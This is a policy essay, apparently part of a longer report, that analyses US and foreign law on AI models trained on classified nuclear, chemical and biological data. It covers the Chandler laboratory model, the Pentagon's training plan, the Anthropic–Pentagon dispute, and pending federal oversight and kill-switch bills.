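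If courts did protect weights, the government would have to show that release would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher doubt that most fears about AI could meet this test without hard evidence. The government would have a better chance with a nuclear secret, because the damage nuclear weapons do is well known. But it would still have to show that releasing this particular model would cause that damage, and a country that downloads a good design still needs years to produce the material. Warren accepted that shortening such a project was immediate harm, but a higher court might not.

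Licensing the release of models would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing. According to Mark and Scher, a licensing system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The born-secret rule would fit poorly into such a system, because the guides that specify what is secret are often classified themselves.

### Three models compared

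The law is least certain for a public model that works out a secret from open sources. The government's case would depend entirely on the born-secret reading and, under the department's regulations, on a written decision by one of two officials. The public notice of that decision could itself do damage, because even without details, foreign intelligence agencies would learn from it that a model had recently produced information worth having.

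Companies also lack a clear way to find out whether the law treats their model's knowledge as secret. Large companies can talk to officials informally, but smaller developers may build equally capable models without knowing whom to contact. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises this question and to set up a process for checking models. The checks would cover open-weight models and AI systems that can do scientific research on their own and might reconstruct a secret using other software.

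A laboratory model trained on Restricted Data raises no such doubts about where the secret came from, because the documents were already secret. The laboratory's staff also have clearances and contracts that bind them. Under a separate offence in the U.S. Code, a current or former government employee or contractor who knowingly gives Restricted Data to an unauthorised person can be fined up to $12,500. The government doesn't have to prove that the insider intended harm or had reason to expect it. An engineer who copied the weights for a friend would commit this offence if the weights count as Restricted Data, and could face heavier charges under other laws.

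The laboratory model is hard to declassify. An official can review a report line by line and remove the sensitive parts, but nobody can do this with eight billion weights. The cautious course is to give the entire model the same classification as the most secret document in its training data. A laboratory that trained a general-purpose model on a single secret page might then be unable to share it with anyone outside, even if the model had learned nothing from the page.

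No official guidance on how to classify model weights appears to be public. The nearest rules allow a collection to be classified even if none of the items in it is. Executive Order 13526, which governs ordinary classified information, allows this if the collection reveals a connection that the separate items don't. The Energy Department's regulations also provide for "classification by association or compilation" of nuclear information.

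Extending these rules to weights would be reasonable, since a model can infer a fact from scattered hints that no reviewer would have withheld. A laboratory could then train a model only on unclassified documents and end up with a classified one. But officials apply the rules to collections that a person can look through, whereas they would have to test a model to find out what connections it had made.

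An open-weight model trained on both public text and Restricted Data would be the clearest violation and the hardest to remedy. If a contractor further trained a downloadable model on a mixture of published papers and secret reports, then posted the weights, the contractor would know what was in the training data. Posting the weights would count as communication, just as printing an article does. An injunction could still help before the release, but it would do little afterwards, like the injunction against The Progressive once the Press Connection had gone to print.

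The contractor might claim that the model had learned the secret from the published papers. Under the born-secret reading this is no defence, because the source of the information doesn't matter. The source would matter a great deal for a developer who had unknowingly collected a leaked document from the internet, because that developer would have had no reason to believe it was secret. If the government warned the developer, the warning would confirm that the document was genuine, just as the government's court statements confirmed Morland's design.

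The government may not get to examine such a model before its release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that many American companies use. In any case, an American court could do little about weights that a foreign company had published.

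### State laws and the limits of secrecy

Federal secrecy law could also block state laws on AI. Zhang and Henderson use the example of SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have made developers liable for mass casualties from CBRN weapons that their models helped create. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act already regulates nuclear information and contains no savings clause, a provision that keeps other laws in force. Courts might therefore conclude that Congress left the states no room to regulate that information.

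This is less clear than they suggest. The section of the U.S. Code just before the injunction power provides that the Act's secrecy offences "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". That may refer only to federal laws, such as the Espionage Act, but a state could argue that it includes state laws too. The Supreme Court also ruled in Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee (1984) that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a state from awarding damages for plutonium contamination. So a state law that made developers pay for harm would have a better chance of surviving a challenge than one that listed the nuclear facts a model must not reveal. Neither argument affects what states do about chemical and biological weapons, which the Act doesn't cover.

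Zhang and Henderson end by doubting whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps towards a weapon. This makes sense for anything a model can derive from published physics, particularly as guards already protect the material that a bomb needs. It is less persuasive for test results and failure records, which a model can't deduce. Keeping these secret still works, provided that nobody releases a model trained on them.

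British law gives somewhat more protection to people who combine public facts. The Atomic Energy Act 1946 makes it an offence to pass on information about atomic plant or processes without permission, but only if the person knows that the information describes such plant or processes. Repeating information that has lawfully become public is not an offence. A British developer could therefore defend a model that repeats published facts, and could also argue that it did not know what the weights contained. It is unclear whether the exception for public information would cover a new conclusion that the model drew from those facts. A 2001 law makes it a crime to disclose information that might endanger the security of nuclear sites or material, if the person intends to endanger that security or is reckless about doing so. That offence would apply more readily to a model trained on guard schedules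 than to one trained on warhead designs.

### Chemistry and biology

No born-secret rule exists for chemical or biological weapons. Under Executive Order 13526, the government can classify information in these fields only if it owns, produced or controls that information. If a company's private experiments show how to make a virus more dangerous, the results' content alone doesn't make them secret.

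American law mostly controls dangerous substances themselves. Laboratories must register to hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and an international treaty limits who may make or keep the chemicals used in weapons. Export rules require licences for some technical data but generally exempt anything already published. Policies on hazardous research work largely through conditions on government funding, so they have less influence over companies that pay for their own experiments.

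One federal law restricts information on every kind of weapon of mass destruction. It forbids teaching someone to make or use such a weapon if the teacher intends that it be used in a violent federal crime, or knows that the student intends this. A developer who releases a model to the general public normally has neither that intent nor that knowledge. A much lower standard, "reason to believe", applies only to nuclear data.

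The limits of these controls became clear in 2011, when two research teams made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. American advisers recommended that the journals leave out key details, but they had no power to order it. They later withdrew most of their objections, and both papers appeared in 2012. The strongest legal restriction on the work came from export rules rather than secrecy rules. The Dutch government required one of the scientists, Ron Fouchier, to get an export licence before sending his paper to the journal.

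Export rules could also apply to weights. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department announced licence requirements for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, regardless of their training data. It exempted weights that developers had already published, and in May it said it would rescind the whole rule. NTIA, another part of the department, had earlier considered requiring developers to get approval before releasing weights, in its report *Policy Approaches*. Supporters told the agency that such restrictions could keep models trained on biological data away from people who want to make weapons.

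The idea of a born-secret rule for biology came up in the Progressive case. The Federation of American Scientists told Warren that recombinant DNA, then a new technology, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, and also raise questions that the public needed to discuss. A rule modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would cover a great deal of ordinary medicine. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels are much narrower, because they would restrict only certain new data and the weights of models trained on the most hazardous part of it. Until Congress passes a law of this kind, a company that trains a model on its own unpublished virus experiments can usually release the weights without asking permission.

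## Who controls a model trained on restricted data

Owning a secret document does not give an institution full control over a model trained on it. One company may own the model, another may run the computers, and an agency may decide who can log in. Control consists of six powers that different organisations can hold:

1. choosing the data
2. running the training, which includes picking the starting model and judging the result
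3. holding the weights and deciding who else gets a copy
4. deciding who may use the model
5. deciding what they may use it for
6. switching the model off or deleting it

A drug company that trains its own model on its own experiments can hold all six. In government work, several organisations usually share them, because agencies own the secret data and private companies own most of the best models. The table compares Chandler (the weapons laboratories' shared model), a Pentagon plan to train companies' models on classified data, and an ordinary commercial model.

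| Power | Chandler | Pentagon's plan | A company's public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Each laboratory keeps its own | The Pentagon keeps ownership | The company, within its suppliers' terms |
| Training run | Each laboratory trains a copy; a server at Sandia combines them | In an accredited data centre; who runs it is not public | The company |
| Weights | Every laboratory receives the combined version; final ownership is not public | Not public | The company, unless it publishes them |
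| Access | The laboratories; detailed rules are not public | The Pentagon grants clearances; rules for users are not public | The company |
| Permitted use | NNSA and the laboratories; detailed rules are not public | Contract terms are not public; the Pentagon wants "all lawful purposes" | The company's terms, within the law |
| Stopping or deleting | Not public | Not public | The company, though the government has forced a suspension |

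Some of the missing answers are probably in contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

### The weapons laboratories and their suppliers

Chandler makes the government less dependent on AI companies than the other arrangements do. Meta had already published Llama's weights, so the laboratories have their own copies, and Meta can't take them back. Meta did have some say over permitted use at the start, because Llama's standard terms forbade military and nuclear uses. In November 2024 the company announced an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors.

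Control among the laboratories is more complicated. Suppose Livermore discovers after an eight-round training run that one of its documents should not have been included. Each laboratory has received eight combined versions of the weights and produced eight of its own. The server has produced the same eight combined versions and received 24 from the laboratories. If everyone kept every copy, there are 80 files, and up to 76 could carry a trace of the document. Livermore holds only 16 of those. NNSA oversees all three laboratories and pays for the project, so it could presumably order the others to delete their copies, but this would also erase everything else the model had learned in those rounds.

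At Los Alamos, OpenAI and the laboratory divide control differently. OpenAI's models run on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that researchers from all three weapons laboratories share. OpenAI owns the models, while the laboratory owns the machine and guards the model files. OpenAI presumably can't switch off the laboratory's copies from outside, but its agreement with the laboratory presumably limits how they can be used. If the laboratory trained one of these models further on Restricted Data, a single file would contain both OpenAI's trade secrets and the government's nuclear secrets. The laboratory couldn't return that file when the agreement ended, so OpenAI would have to trust cleared officials to confirm that they had deleted it.

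Amazon supplies the infrastructure for the cloud environment that NNSA opened for Restricted Data in June 2026. NNSA says the environment will connect the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites through shared tools while keeping boundaries between them. In its announcement, NNSA did not say whether Amazon's employees can ever access the data or who holds the encryption keys.

If NNSA let the laboratories put their documents in a shared cloud, it could also do without federated training and keep a single set of weights. Auditors would have fewer copies to trace, and models would be easier to delete. But a thief or a dishonest administrator would need to attack only one place.

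The cloud will support the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to build a platform of supercomputers, federal datasets and AI models for science, and to run it under existing rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. The department must also vet outside partners, set uniform rules for their access to data and models, and write clear policies on who owns any resulting inventions. The order calls for agreements on sharing models but leaves their terms to the department, so it doesn't settle who may hold the weights of a model trained on secrets or who must delete them.

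### The Pentagon's plan for companies' models

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. A defence official told the magazine that training would take place in accredited data centres, where the Pentagon would combine its data with a copy of a company's model. According to The Decoder's summary, the Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. Officials planned first to test how well the models did with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

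Companies' models were already processing classified documents, for example to help analyse targets in Iran. Earlier contracts for training had covered only commercially available data and older image-recognition models. The plan would therefore be a new step, and it leaves open who would control the trained copy. The Pentagon would own the data and the company would own the original model, but the trained copy would contain something from both.

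The Pentagon has since brought many more companies onto its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that it signed agreements with seven companies on 1 May, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. Oracle joined later that day. The agreements cover networks for secret data and a more sensitive tier semi-officially called Impact Level 7, though some companies were still finalising details (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agreements are for running models, so they don't show that the training plan has gone ahead.

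Nor do the military versions of commercial chatbots released in late summer. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* describes ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government as custom models for jobs such as routine paperwork, market research and managing supplies. Staff reach them through GenAI.mil, which 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people already use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, counts GenAI.mil among the department's unclassified tools. There is no public sign that training on classified data has begun, although the Pentagon might not announce it.

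### Secrets that reach the wrong colleague

A model kept inside a secure building can still reveal secrets to people there who aren't cleared to know them. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told MIT Technology Review that this was the biggest risk in the Pentagon's plan. Departments with different clearances might share one model, which could then give the name of a secret agent, for example, to people who aren't supposed to have it. Mehta thought keeping the data off the public internet and away from the company that built the model would be much easier.

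This kind of leak can happen without bad intent. Suppose the Pentagon trains one model on the files of many offices, and one file records that 300 soldiers will go to northern Norway in February. A clerk who buys uniforms asks how many winter coats to order. The model recommends ordering 300 more than last year, suitable for Arctic weather, to arrive before February. The clerk was allowed to use the model and asked an ordinary question, but now knows roughly what the army is planning.

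Retrieval avoids this by checking each user's permissions, which a trained model can't do. If an agency controls access to ten subjects separately, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of permissions. A library can handle all of them with one list of users. A fully trained model would need a separate version for each combination that employees actually hold. There would be far fewer than 1,024 versions, but they could still require a lot of training.

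The agency could instead let only people cleared for all ten subjects use the model. That would be safe in this respect but would exclude most of the people the agency wanted to help. It could also train a small adapter for each subject and load only those that match a user's clearances. This would need only ten adapters, but several adapters may not work well together, and the agency would have to keep each subject's data out of the other adapters during training.

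Companies already sell tools that help the government use AI securely. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded Ask Sage, an AI platform that thousands of Defense Department teams use, told Fortune (2026) that this market was probably worth $2 billion. Much of the demand comes from agencies that want to use a model without putting secrets into its weights.

### Whether companies should have the data

Heidy Khlaaf, who doubts that NNSA's tests of Claude prove much, also objects to AI companies getting such data at all. She asked in WIRED whether people want largely unregulated corporations to have access to highly sensitive national security data. Nuclear and military systems have to meet limits on risk that societies worked out over decades. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, her colleague at the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies have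 replaced those limits with vaguer and weaker ones of their own, and have used talk of an arms race to justify it. This, they argue, leaves the companies to decide how much danger to human life is acceptable.

Private contractors have handled nuclear secrets for decades (a Honeywell subsidiary manages Sandia, for example), so the objection to private access needs some qualification. But those contractors work under detailed government rules and do their weapons work only for the government. An AI company sells nearly the same product to everyone, and the engineers who learn what works on secret data may go back to the commercial version the next week, where they can use that knowledge without copying a document. So it matters less whether a company is private than whether it accepts the same clearances, inspections and separation of staff as weapons contractors.

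Officials mostly answer that they have no choice, because companies now lead the field. Brandon Williams, who runs NNSA, said the government "can no longer set the pace" or the terms. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, he said that NNSA had been the leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years because it needed to model thermonuclear explosions, but that it now can't take five to seven years to buy a system. Williams compared AI to a river with industry in the fastest current. An agency that builds its own separate system drifts towards the bank, and industry has moved further ahead by the time the system is finished.

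Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made much the same case in remarks published by George Washington University. He said that Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the Pentagon was "just catching up". Some Pentagon staff agree. One official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, partly because staff can't yet build agents on GenAI.mil.

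This is a good argument for using companies' models, but a weaker one for giving companies the data. Chandler shows that a laboratory can train a published model without letting its developer see anything. But the laboratory has to start from an open-weight model, which is usually weaker than the best closed ones, and do without the engineers who know the model best. The Pentagon's plan is a compromise, in which a closed model is brought to the data and company staff rarely see the data. That probably would not satisfy Khlaaf and West, because it deals with secrecy but does not settle who decides whether the model is safe enough.

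### Who sets the limits on use

The company that supplies a model may also want a say in how the government uses it. This led to an open conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026. Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the software for "all lawful purposes". When negotiations failed, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court.

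The Pentagon's position rests on a reasonable principle. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and it would be strange if a supplier could veto a military operation that Congress had allowed. But Congress wrote much of the relevant law before these models existed, so a use can be lawful only because nobody has considered it yet. A company may also know better than its customer that a model is too unreliable for a task. Anthropic was willing to lose a large customer over its conditions, which at least suggests that it meant them.

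The legal outcome was still uncertain in September. Michael said the Pentagon had acted under two laws. A federal court in California had already ruled in the case over one, and TechRadar reported that that designation had been overturned. But Michael said the second designation still stood because the appeals court in Washington hearing the challenge had not suspended it.

By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic to other suppliers and expected to finish that month. TechRadar reports that Google and OpenAI now allow the Pentagon to use their models for "any lawful government purpose". A company's limits therefore constrain the government only until it finds another supplier. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever one thought of the dispute, and the Pentagon now deliberately uses several.

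Training a model on restricted data would make it harder for the Pentagon to change suppliers. It could move its documents to a new company's model, but not what the old model had learned from them. It would have to repeat the training and testing, and the first company might demand that it stop using its copy of the old model. An agency that wants to stay independent should settle these terms before training starts, while it can still switch easily.

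Neither of Anthropic's two conditions would have restricted work on nuclear weapons. The US government can lawfully design warheads, so a contract that allows all lawful uses leaves decisions about that work to the officials and lawmakers who oversee the weapons programme.

### What the executive branch reviews

The main federal measure on advanced models is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies are to develop classified benchmarks, and the results determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can give the government up to 30 days to examine such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

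The benchmarks measure what a model can do in cyberattack and defence. A company's model trained on unpublished virus experiments could be dangerous in biology and still fall outside the order because it is bad at hacking. The Commerce Department's AI centre tests for biological and chemical risks, but under separate voluntary agreements. The order's review is also voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short. It adds that storing sensitive details about many models in federal computers would create a new target for attackers.

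Outsiders can't tell how the review works in practice. The White House has given some companies a general description of it but has not published the details, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Advocacy groups have written to ask for those details, and the non-profit Protect Democracy has sued.

Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. The memorandum comes closer than the executive order to covering a model trained on secrets. But the agencies that are supposed to adopt AI quickly must also judge whether it is reliable.

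The government can also go beyond the voluntary system and stop a company's model without the company's agreement. It did so in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Congressional Research Service links the action to a model's advanced cyber capabilities.

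That power works because the company that wants to run the model is separate from the government that wants to stop it. In Chandler's case, NNSA would have both roles. An official who thought the model should be switched off would have to persuade an agency that had paid for it and whose head has publicly promised faster weapon design.

### Bills in Congress

The incoming Congress has many AI safety proposals to consider, most of them aimed at companies. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer of 2026, would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency. The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

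The U.S. House of Representatives' bill *The Frontier Act* (2026) excludes from its definition of risk information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from another source. A model that repeats a library book would therefore not count as a risk on that ground, but one that reveals the result of an unpublished experiment could. This exclusion focuses the definition on what a model adds to public knowledge, which the evidence suggests is roughly the right focus.

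The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so if a weapons laboratory used its model to improve a warhead, the bill would not treat that as a catastrophic risk. The exception doesn't obviously cover poor security at the laboratory, because a thief who used the model would not be engaged in lawful federal activity. But the bill's duties fall on companies that develop frontier models, so it would probably not apply to the laboratory at all.

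The bill may change before it gets a vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model, and information about its training, before releasing it. The same requirement would apply before they deployed a substantially modified version, which could include one trained further on restricted data. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible extension of another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline,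 the developer could go ahead. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says the review would cover whether a model could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testing groups can't replace the government because they lack the staff and the clearances.

An older Senate bill would give the job to the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill, proposed by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The department has the expertise for nuclear questions, but NNSA is part of it, so it wouldn't be independent of Chandler.

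The Senate bill would apply only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that threshold fits restricted data badly. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations per weight per token. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so for the version with 70 billion weights,

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

which is about one-sixteenth of the threshold. Training that model once on Sandia's 150 million tokens would add only 6.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one part in 100,000. A rule of this kind measures how much computing a model has used and takes no account of what it read. It would miss Chandler, and it would also miss a company that trained a small model on dangerous private data.

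Other proposals deal with the power to stop a model. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. The companies would also have to build the technical means to do it. Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend one. According to Reuters, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. It would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

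Nuclear weapons get little attention in these proposals. Anthropic's draft, as Reuters reports it, leaves them out, and MeriTalk's account of the Gottheimer bill doesn't list them. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for federal standards and independent audits names chemical and biological threats, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Guards and secrecy laws may make up for this with public models, but nuclear weapons are also the field in which the government is training its own models, so the gap is largest for the models the public knows least about.

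*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a congressional proposal from November, comes closest to covering military models. It has three parts:

- Federal agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories would set hazard levels for AI, much as they already grade nuclear facilities, and specify safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.
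- Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to the facilities and the models.
- AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before use, as a new weapon does. Contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties and civil liability.

The third part would apply to a model trained under the Pentagon's plan if the military used it for such missions. The framework also criticises legal protections written for makers of conventional weapons that can now shield AI companies when their models fail. These protections matter more when the model is secret, because an injured person may not be able to find out what went wrong.

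It is less clear whether the framework would cover Chandler. The examiners would work inside AI companies, and helping engineers study old parts might not count as a high-risk mission. The weapons laboratories would also help define the hazard levels, so someone else would need to decide which level applies to their model.

The annual defence bill, which Congress is still finishing, could also set rules for military AI, but in November the debate over its AI provisions was mainly about chip exports to China. Lau and colleagues describe a push by both parties to add stricter export controls after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. Those controls would affect which countries can train large models, but not what data the United States uses to train its own.

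### Company policies, European rules and treaties

AI companies' safety policies don't fill the gap because they are voluntary and companies can change them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published policies describing how they will keep the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, says the three leading developers have each walked back or worked around their own commitments. In September 2026, the heads of several large companies signed an accord with Trump that includes internal and external safety audits, but it is also voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

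Even a company that kept all its promises would have trouble applying its policy to a model it had handed over for secret training. Most of its staff wouldn't have the clearance to query the trained model, and the few who did couldn't tell their colleagues what they had found. Most of the company would therefore know only how the model behaved before it was handed over.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. California's law excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act does in much the same words. Even without that exclusion, a state would struggle to inspect a federal weapons laboratory.

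The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including assessing and reducing serious risks. But the Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, could therefore train a model on its warhead archive without being bound by the Act. A European drug company that trained a model on private virus data would not be exempt, although a small specialised model might not be powerful enough for the extra duties to apply.

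International inspectors check materials and facilities, but they have no routine way to examine the weights of a classified model. The International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for nuclear material, and in the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers it inspects only what they offer. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can inspect chemical plants, and the treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five nuclear powers to help other states build nuclear weapons, which would seem to bar them from giving those states a model trained on warhead records, but nobody is responsible for checking that they don't.

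That leaves the people who already oversee secret weapons programmes. In the United States, congressional committees can question NNSA in closed hearings, and GAO and the Energy Department's inspector general can send in cleared auditors, all without a new AI law. Chandler's money comes from a computing budget that Congress approves every year, so Congress could make part of it conditional on a classified report. The report could list every copy of the weights, the most sensitive data used in training, everyone who can use the model, and the official with the authority to delete it.
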